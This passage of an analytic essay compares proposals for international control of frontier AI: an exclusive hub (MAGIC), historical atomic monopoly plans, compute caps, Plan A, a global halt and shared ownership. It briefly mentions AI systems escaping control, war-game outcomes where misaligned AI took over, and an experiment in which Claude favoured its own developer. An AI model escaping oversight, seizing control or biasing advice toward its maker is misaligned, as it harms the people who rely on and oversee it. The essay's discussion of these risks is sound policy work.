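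The United States also has some room to slow down, since it hosts roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft, so that democracies can lengthen their lead and then use it to slow down. But China's leaders see such measures as proof that the slowdown is a trick. In terms of the race model, the policy increases enmity as well as the lead. Axios also notes that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap, which limits how long the lead would last.

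Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests a less ambitious approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. This approach doesn't require the countries to trust each other, but it also doesn't slow the race between them.

The China argument is a strong objection to one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a joint project of the United States and its allies, since MacAskill argues that pooling their resources could lengthen their lead over competitors, though he accepts that bureaucracy could shorten it. However, a hub founded to beat China would have the same reason to hurry as the companies it replaced. It could be careful only while China was far behind or had accepted a matching limit.

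## Banning frontier development outside the hub

A hub with three to ten times as much compute as its rivals could pause for perhaps seven to fifteen months before they caught up. Banning frontier development outside the hub is meant to stop them from catching up at all. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest version, in which one institution develops advanced AI and its member states forbid everyone else from doing so.

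### The MAGIC proposal

MAGIC would have four features: it would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

A worldwide moratorium would keep training runs above a set amount of compute exclusive to the hub. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP at first. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs and check each other's enforcement. Later they would also track AI chips through a directory, and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that didn't join or broke the rules.

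MAGIC would begin with systems about as capable as the best existing ones (GPT-4, at the time) and try to build versions that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems, and if not, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. Any country could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Openness to all members conflicts with secrecy, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose that as many countries as possible join the ban but that few people have access to the most advanced research.

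Most AI work would stay legal. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples of narrow systems the ban would not cover. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), adds a middle tier, in which companies could train models somewhat below the moratorium limit if they first convinced a regulator that the risk was acceptable. Smaller models would need no permission.

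Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not discuss whether governments would agree to such a ban or what laws would enforce it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoria first, which would then lead to a treaty. They also do not say how members would vote.

The claim that the ban would need no new monitoring inside each country looks too optimistic. The argument is that cloud companies already know how large their customers' training runs are, but companies such as Google and Meta train frontier models in their own data centres, so the company reporting an illegal run could be the one conducting it.

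They also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but industry had a substitute for those. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Narrow AI might replace general systems for some commercial purposes, but a military that expects superintelligence to win wars will not accept narrow AI instead.

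### The Atomic Development Authority

Governments have seriously considered a monopoly of this kind once before. In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal report for the US State Department. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in Atomic Archive's text, proposed that the Authority own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and plants that could make bomb material. The Authority would also have done its own research on atomic explosives. It would have spread its plants among many countries so that none gained a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Countries and companies could have run small research reactors, and later power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority.

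The consultants wanted ownership because they thought inspection alone would fail. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what happens to the output of every mine, whereas if only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation, whatever its purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that an international AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other strict controls, though it might erode national sovereignty.

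The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, his main changes were to give private industry a larger role in mining and refining, make a survey of Soviet resources the first step, and demand swift punishment that no country could veto. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers, including the Soviet Union, could veto a punishment. Baruch insisted in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise.

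Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

The veto probably mattered little, though it got most of the attention. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, no veto could stop the others from responding as they liked, up to declaring war. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that some delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic".

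The two sides also disagreed about who should go first, which was harder to resolve. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the control system proved itself, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned before serious talks. Baruch's sequence would have let the Americans learn about Soviet uranium and then withdraw, having given up almost nothing. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown a potential attacker what the Soviet Union had and where. On 31 December 1946 the plan received ten votes in favour, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and by early 1947 it had failed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

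The failure of the Baruch Plan does not show that a monopoly cannot work. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. But an AI agreement would face the same problem of who goes first. The United States would have to stop its companies while it still had doubts about secret Chinese projects, or China would have to open its data centres while American companies were still training.

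After 1946, governments settled for the IAEA, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear activities but does not own them. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

### Uranium and compute

Compute is often compared to uranium because both are physical, require expensive plants, and come in measurable grades, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out. Compute is easier to control in one respect, because one company fabricates almost every leading AI chip, whereas the Authority would have had to survey the whole world for uranium.

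AI chips are harder to control than uranium in most respects. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on uranium being indispensable for a bomb, concentrated in few places and of little commercial use, so an international body could have taken over the entire industry without many people noticing. AI chips support an industry with close to $1 trillion of investment a year, and nobody proposes that a hub should own all of them.

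The best argument for the 1946 plan is weaker when applied to a ban on large training runs. The plan's consultants thought it far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to catch a lawful one being run unlawfully. The Authority's inspectors would have looked for prohibited mines and plants, whereas an AI inspector would have to tell whether a legal data centre full of legal chips was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. A hub could recover the advantage by banning large clusters outside its control instead of large training runs, but that rule would be much more drastic, since companies also need large clusters to serve their customers.

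By the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance shrinks tenfold every two years, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink at that rate. Stolen model weights can also be copied any number of times, unlike a stolen bomb.

### How a compute limit works

A compute limit forbids training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This is a crude measure, because what matters is what the model can do, but a regulator can calculate the number before a run starts, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities.

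MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought in January 2026, sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, far more than GPT-4's training is thought to have used. Members could train a larger model outside the hub only with the hub's approval and under oversight to verify that they were not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". A developer with a model that had this ability could start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the hub.

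A very large model for weather or protein structures could probably meet the second condition. A general-purpose frontier model probably could not, because writing software and analysing experiments make up much of AI research and are also among the skills customers most want. The rule would therefore ban nearly all large general-purpose models outside the hub, unless regulators read "meaningfully" generously. The overseers would also have to test for the ability during training, because by the end the model would already have it.

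An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak. A cluster of 100,000 such chips does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would reach the limit in 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. A million chips would take about 29 days. If each chip did 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the smaller cluster would need 386 days, and at 5 × 10¹⁴ it would need 231.

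The limit has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 will be as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ in 2026. A limit left at 10²⁷ would then allow models with ten times the effective compute of those it was written to stop. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep out equally capable models, and how long H100 chips would take to reach it.

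| Limit (FLOP) | Year in which it matches 10²⁷ in 2026 | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2026 | 79 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 2028 | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2030 | 290 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 2032 | 29 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |

Lower limits are harder to enforce. The Colossus cluster drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 chips would need around 150 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. By 2030 a violator would need only 1,000 chips, drawing 1.5 megawatts, to reach the limit in 290 days, and an ordinary commercial building could hold them. With newer chips, the violator would need even fewer.

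Algorithms might also improve much faster. MacAskill describes a scenario in which American leaders think algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Then 10²² FLOP would achieve what had taken 10²⁷, and a single H100 could supply it in 290 days. No inspectorate could find one chip, so the ban would depend on keeping the algorithms secret. The hub would be a likely source of such algorithms. It might, for safety, develop methods for getting the same ability out of smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that these methods, if leaked, could make the largest existing models far more powerful. They would therefore have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

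Setting the limit low from the start avoids some of this but bans much more. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty, forbids models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, well below GPT-4's estimated total. It requires regulation from 10²¹ FLOP, which would cover anyone who trained a model on a single H100 chip for 29 days. The treaty bans possession as well as training, so governments would have to make people delete existing models above the cap, including any whose weights the public has downloaded.

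Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Most training uses shorter numbers, so a company could argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP. A workable treaty would need rules for converting between kinds of operations and for adding up the compute of runs that build on each other.

### Should the ban exempt the hub?

The main justification for banning frontier development outside the hub is that nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely. One objection is that, if this is true, it applies to an international laboratory as much as to OpenAI, and a system that escaped would do the same damage whoever had trained it. If going past the limit is dangerous, the hub should not do it either, and if it is safe, other countries will want to do it for their own important projects. Exempting the hub also makes the ban harder to defend politically, because people may accept a ban on everyone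 but are less likely to accept one that exempts a single organisation.

Miotti's two papers differ on whether the ban covers the hub itself. *Taking control* explicitly exempts MAGIC from the moratorium. The draft treaty has no such exemption and bans AGI for every country, although an international agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build AGI safely. Some other proposed treaties would stop everyone, including any hub, without promising an alternative project.

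One reply is that the exemption is conditional. Miotti would let MAGIC build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had strong positive evidence of safety, and MAGIC could wait for that evidence because it would have no rivals. This answers much of the objection, but Miotti concedes that experts do not currently know how to show that a system is safe in this sense. If MAGIC kept to the standard, it might do only safety research for many years while frontier development was banned everywhere else. Its members, having paid for AGI, would then press it to lower the standard.

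The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had already replied to the same objection. They judged dangerous activities to be "far less dangerous" when an international organisation carried them out on behalf of all nations than when competing nations did. This was convincing in 1946, because the main fear was that a government would use the bomb, and shared ownership makes that less likely. Shared ownership of AI also helps prevent deliberate misuse and racing, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because an AI system, unlike uranium, could try to escape.

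The strength of the objection also depends on what the hub replaces. A hub that scales up adds risk compared with a total ban, but it probably reduces risk compared with open competition, because there would be fewer attempts, even if each were equally dangerous. The exemption therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks a total ban would soon collapse. A ban that applies only outside the hub might last longer, because it also offers countries a share in the hub.

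Another argument for frontier development at the hub is that regulators need technical knowledge. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognise misuse and redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as discoveries came in. A compute limit also has to be updated, and a body that never trains models would struggle to know what 10²⁶ FLOP can now produce. But this justifies only experiments around the limit, not a rush by the hub to build superintelligence.

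The case for exempting the hub from the ban depends on how good a test the hub must pass before each increase in scale. Someone other than the hub's managers should judge the results. Without such a test, the objection seems right.

### Detection and penalties

Miotti's treaty contains most of the detection measures that a ban would need. Countries would report where their large concentrations of AI chips are and how many chips they hold. Inspectors would verify those sites, check that nobody was using them for forbidden training, and look for undeclared ones. Governments would protect whistleblowers, which may be the most valuable measure, since a large training run needs many skilled people and any of them could report it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, so there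 would be few organisations to monitor.

One gap is that a chip directory would initially miss the smuggled chips already in China. The other is political. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted equally invasive ones. Great powers would have more to hide with AI, because cyberattack software loses most of its value once a rival has seen it.

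Enforcement would also have to be quick. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which he considered too short for long debate. A country with a million H100s could reach the 10²⁷ limit in 29 days, so inspectors would have to notice the run, convince other governments and get someone to stop it in less than a month. Miotti therefore proposes a "kill switch", meaning arrangements for officials to halt a training run or withdraw a model at once, with drills every few months to see how long it takes. This helps when a company breaks the rules in a country that wants to enforce them, but not when the government itself is behind the run, because the officials who could halt it work for that government.

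Baruch's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy listed offences that translate fairly well to AI, such as running a dangerous project without a licence, seizing the international Authority's property or obstructing its work. He also suggested punishing individuals as well as states. That is worth reviving, because executives and researchers may fear prison more than a government fears sanctions. For states, Miotti suggests sanctions and export controls, while MacAskill's treaty would cut offenders off from all AI-related trade.

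A ban also needs someone to decide whether a country has broken it. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, so the 1946 dispute over the veto would start again. MacAskill's treaty avoids the Security Council but requires two-thirds of the votes for enforcement decisions. The United States would hold 52%, enough to block any penalty against itself unless the final text barred members from voting on their own cases. Such a rule would be fairer, but Wallace's point would still apply, since no vote can force a superpower to stop. Other countries could refuse to sell it chips or go to war, and a government that expected superintelligence within the year might accept either risk. A ban that covers great powers would therefore have to rely less on punishment than on making a secret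 training run physically difficult, by controlling the supply of chips and the machines that make them.

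## Whether control needs a single hub

A ban on frontier development outside a hub combines two separate ideas, a limit on how fast anyone may advance frontier AI and a single organisation to advance it. Many people who want the limit see no need for the organisation, or think it would make things worse. Their alternatives range from a halt for everyone to wider ownership of existing companies.

### Many projects under one speed limit

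*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's forecasters call this course "Plan A" and recommend it as the least bad plan they know of, but they do not predict that it will happen.

Plan A would start with the two governments jointly controlling the supply of new AI chips and tracing the existing ones, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and manufacturers' customer records would lead to many of the rest. The forecasters estimate that this search would find about 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then move to licensed data centres, where each government's auditors could check what the other side's chips were doing. The devices for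 this monitoring need another year or two of work.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training and selling models, under a capability ceiling that the US and Chinese governments raised at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. They would keep the models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and put vast numbers of the models to work on alignment. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results, without a global regulator.

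Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described two further requirements in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from late July. Developers would have to publish how they train frontier models, though conversations with customers would stay private. The deal would also have to be reversible. Compute would keep growing while the deal lasted, so a race that restarted after it collapsed might have ten or even a hundred times as much. Each side would therefore get a way to destroy the other's new data centres, either through remote kill switches or by having them built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the data centres without starting a world war.

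A single hub would end the race by merging the competing developers. Plan A keeps them separate but removes most of the benefit of rushing, because a secret lead would be very hard to build. Several teams would keep trying different approaches, and outsiders could catch a developer that gave its models a hidden bias. Kokotajlo mentioned an experiment in which Claude was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. A bias like that does less harm if people can see how a company trained its model and switch to an equally good one.

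But publishing everything spreads dangerous methods. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. A member of the team replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge safety. Another participant pointed out that if officials from both countries supervised secret research, both governments would learn the algorithm and either could run it in secret.

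A single hub would still have to decide how open to be. MAGIC would keep its most advanced research secret, while Brundage wants a hub that works transparently, as a global scientific community.

The forecasters do not expect governments to adopt their plan. According to Timewell's summary, when the scenario came out they put the chance of adoption at 3–15% and the chance of companies racing at full speed at 25–50%. Later that month 80,000 Hours reported a range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Combined with the 5–20% range, that implies a chance of about 4–17% that the world both adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The project's members also think there is about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040. All of these figures are guesses, but people who only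 wanted to promote the plan would have chosen more favorable ones.

The project has also run about ten role-playing exercises that began with both governments inclined towards a deal like Plan A. On average these went much better than its other games, about 90 in all, which began without such a deal. This is weak evidence, because the exercises assumed that the hardest step had been taken. The failures are more informative. In about two games, players limited compute without requiring transparency, and researchers made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then dropped the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

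That last outcome points to a weakness Plan A shares with a hub. The American and Chinese governments would decide which algorithms were safe and how much compute each use could have. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI and some of the wealth, but hardly any vote. Astral Codex Ten describes even these benefits as a nice gesture that the plan does not strictly need. A hub could at least give these countries formal votes.

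The companies might not stay independent either. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that an American government that believed in superintelligence would leave the technology in private hands, since the government already has legal powers to take over companies. If the reader is right, Plan A could turn into two national hubs monitoring each other.

### A halt for everyone

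Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, want no project, joint or otherwise, to continue towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in Miotti's draft. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap is below the compute developers had already used by 2025. People could go on using existing models.

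A cap this low is hard to enforce by monitoring data centres alone, since 100 H100 chips could reach it in about 290 days and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues would therefore gather existing chips into monitored sites and also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. If sanctions failed, the coalition would disrupt forbidden projects.

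The case for a halt over the alternatives, including a joint project, rests on the point that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. The same point underlies the objection to exempting a hub from its own ban. While it lasted, a halt would also reduce the pressure to race more than a hub would.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Verification might expose sensitive information, and the powers needed to enforce the treaty could help authoritarian rulers, though they think the present course is worse in this respect. They also accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

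Kokotajlo's main objection is that a halt would not last. When it collapsed, development would resume at full speed, whereas under Plan A expert-level AIs would have spent the intervening years on alignment. A secret project would also gain ground while other developers were stopped. The history of arms control gives him some support. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

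Kokotajlo thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not under current race conditions. A rough calculation might therefore assume a 60% chance of catastrophe if a halt collapses and no chance if it holds. The halt is then safer than Plan A, which has a 15% chance of catastrophe, only if its chance of collapse is below 25% (0.15 ÷ 0.6). The forecasters give their own, milder deal a 50% chance of failing or weakening by 2040, so 25% looks optimistic for a stricter one unless a frightening accident changes what governments will accept.

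### Red lines first

Some critics think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. They argue that merging all the frontier companies, combined with a pause, would make the world safer, but that merging bitter rivals is much harder than setting up a new agency. The European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed is more politically realistic, but the critics expect it to trail the leading companies by two or three generations and do little to change how they behave. A centre for safety research would produce knowledge that nobody was obliged to use. In the critics' view, the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research.

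The critics would have governments first agree on red lines, things that no developer may do or allow its systems to do, and then create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. This order has precedents. The EU passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold, and countries agreed a general convention on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set detailed controls. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all already called for international oversight.

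This is a strong criticism of the European plans as safety policy, though not as industrial policy. But it assumes that politicians who spend time on a laboratory would otherwise spend it on a treaty, which nobody has shown.

Red lines also have weaknesses. Companies would still race up to the line, and inspectors might not detect a violation. For example, a ban on unsupervised AI self-improvement would apply inside companies' research clusters, which great powers are unlikely to open to inspectors.

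### An inspectorate with an allied project

Governments could also have both an inspectorate and a joint project. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University combines them in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would require notice of large training runs and might later require approval. An International AI Agency, which could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, would harmonise their rules and eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries outside this system. In the joint project, the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together.

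The scheme would be enforced mainly through chips. A registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips could respond to coded queries, and a chip that responded too slowly would probably not be where its owner had reported it. Others might stop working without a regularly renewed certificate. These controls would be powerful against most countries but weaker against China, which designs and makes its own AI chips.

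Belfield models the joint project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies join in tiers based partly on how much they pay. The project would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because of AI's military value and the risk of theft.

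Belfield ranks this allied project against a private one and a national one on seven properties. It comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It ranks below the national project on security and last on feasibility. These ranks are his own judgment and do not show how large the gaps are. Its first place on avoiding races is also doubtful, since China might see an allied monopoly as a reason to hurry. The F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending, as Belfield acknowledges, which is a worrying precedent for a project whose lead over its rivals might last only about a year.

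### Spreading ownership

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the host government's rules, with shares that people, funds and governments everywhere could buy. Some classes of share could carry more votes than others, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the classes with more votes. A single country's holding might be capped, for example at 20%.

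Foreign shareholders would worry that the United States might seize a successful company. As safeguards, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres abroad and a technical lock. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. A large group of these countries, perhaps two-thirds, would have to withhold their messages to stop the data centres.

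Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo, which is its greatest advantage. It uses existing company law and private money, while a hub would need a treaty and huge public budgets. He also doubts that a hub with international staff could keep its secrets. He compares fairness using Gini coefficients, which run from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. He puts world share ownership at about 0.90–0.92, compared with 0.96 for an AGI project that all Americans owned equally. This favours shares over a national project, but a hub that divided its profits among many countries by population could be much more equal than either. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence through shares, but doubts that the realistic alternatives would give them more.

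Shares could also weaken the race, because a rival's success would no longer be a total loss. In the race model, two bitter enemies who know neither their own capability nor each other's run a 50% risk of disaster. If each owned 20% of the other's project and cared only about profits, the risk would fall to 33%. Real governments also care about military power, so the effect would be smaller, and Bostrom does not expect shares alone to make America's rivals give up their own projects today. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If governments suppressed all but one, that company would be a single hub owned by its shareholders.

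### Comparing the designs

The table rates each design on five points. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has built any of them.

| Design | Pressure to race | Verification burden | Variety of approaches | Concentration of power | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive hub | Low if all great powers join | High outside the hub, lower inside | Low | Very high | Years: a treaty, then mergers |
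| Plan A | Low while the deal holds | Very high: all large data centres | High | Moderate: two governments set the ceiling | A deal, plus a year or two for devices |
| Halt | Lowest while the treaty holds | Very high: chips and research | Almost none at the frontier | Low among developers, high among enforcers | A treaty, possibly in stages |
| Red lines and inspectorate | High up to the line | Depends on the lines chosen | High | As today | Red lines first, inspectors later |
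| Belfield's combination | Low among allies, high towards China | Moderate: chips and audits | Falls as projects merge | High, within one alliance | Years or decades |
| Open Global Investment | Slightly lower than today | Low | High with many companies, low with one | Moderate: company and host government | Short, since much of it exists |

A single hub would remove only some of the verification work. If only the hub may train large models, inspectors need not study the training methods of ten companies. But they would still have to check other companies' data centres for secret training, as they would under Plan A, and every design that limits outsiders also requires finding hidden chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that research and policy changes now could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. It also predicts severe political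 resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which every design in the table would face.

Time may matter most. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades. If both are right, only measures that one country can take alone will be ready. Kokotajlo now favours the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. The time gained would be limited, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. But Kokotajlo thinks much of China's progress depends on American progress, so Chinese progress might slow as well. A chip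 registry would help every design in the table except perhaps Open Global Investment, so governments could start on one before choosing a design.

### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts, even where it sounds moral. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and Plan A fails that standard by its own estimate of 15%. Kokotajlo compares his plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to a halt if it proved more feasible and stable. So they disagree mainly about how long a halt would last and how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think a solution could take decades, while Kokotajlo thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs working on it.

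Other factual disputes concern how much AI progress depends on compute, whether an international organisation could keep up with private companies, and whether superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near may think red lines or wider share ownership are enough.

Even with better evidence, people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how many deaths from curable diseases to accept in return for a safer future, whether governments may forbid scientists to pursue certain ideas, and who deserves a say. Open Global Investment gives influence to people with money, Plan A gives it to the two strongest states, and a hub could in principle give every country a vote. The choice between an alliance of democracies and a project that includes China depends partly on the factual question of whether China's government would cheat, and partly on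 a value judgment about whether an authoritarian state should share control of the most powerful technology in the world.

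## Safety oversight inside the hub

The case for exempting a hub from its own ban depends on strict oversight. The hub's engineers would have to show that each step towards a more capable model is acceptably safe before they take it. People who did not build the model would judge the evidence and could stop the work.

No frontier developer works under such rules today. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release but does not approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling more powerful models, gives the company's board and senior executives a veto over big advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

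### Brundage's four steps

Brundage gives the clearest account of what a hub should do first, in a plan he sums up as "5-4-5". Members would first reach level 5 on a scale for protecting model weights, then level 4 on a scale of AI safety, and only then build AI at level 5 on a scale of capability. Each is the highest level on its scale.

The first step is to build secure chips and data centres. Brundage says today's big AI data centres are insecure, while the secure ones that governments run are probably much smaller. Some chips have a protected area that is harder to steal from, but when he wrote, around the end of 2024, it could not hold a full-sized model. He thinks governments would have to push Nvidia to fix this, because demand for chips is so high that a single company has little influence. Companies could share a site's guards and power supply while keeping separate chips. Government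 hackers, for instance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), would regularly test the defences by attacking them. The step would succeed when nobody could remove the model weights without many people making a highly visible series of decisions.

The second step is joint safety research. Scientists who study how models work internally now either use open models somewhat behind the frontier or work inside the companies. The hub could let outsiders study its best models on site or through special software. It could also run large numbers of AI systems as safety researchers, which would give people practice in supervising them. Meanwhile the companies would merge their scaling policies into one, and governments, experts and the public would debate how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, as an example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for the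 next tier of capability.

Members would pool their resources to scale up only in the third step, with rigorous tests each time compute or capabilities grew by a set amount. In the fourth step, distribution, the hub would use its strongest models on problems such as disease, sell or give away limited remote access to them, and offer freer access to weaker versions. It might also install models in sealed data centres abroad. It would publish weights last, if at all.

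Brundage chose this order because pooling capabilities first would create a better model for thieves to steal, and members would have no agreed plan for controlling it. In practice the steps would overlap, and the hub would test new safety measures at every level of capability. If safety research fell behind, the hub would slow down after the second step or partway through the third, and its staff could work on useful applications in the meantime.

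The order is sensible, but Brundage does not freeze capabilities during the first two steps, so the companies would keep advancing. If effective compute kept growing about 6.4-fold a year, as estimated earlier, it would grow about 41-fold in two years. The members could finish preparing for one generation of models and then have to scale up a far more powerful one. Either the members have to finish the first two steps quickly, or the companies have to accept a limit on how fast they advance in the meantime. Brundage thinks governments should urgently build the capacity for top-level security even if no hub follows, and this problem affects that part of his plan least.

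### Seven safety features

Brundage says little about who would have the authority to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) covers this in much more detail, though for a project under the US government alone. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

Hastings-Woodhouse says there are four priorities but gives only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI that is smarter than people. It should keep the option of abandoning the race if the evidence looks bad. Its leaders should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without provoking a war. Seven safety features are meant to serve these priorities.

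Technical teams would have a duty to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system that in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Employees who thought the work unsafe could take their case to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

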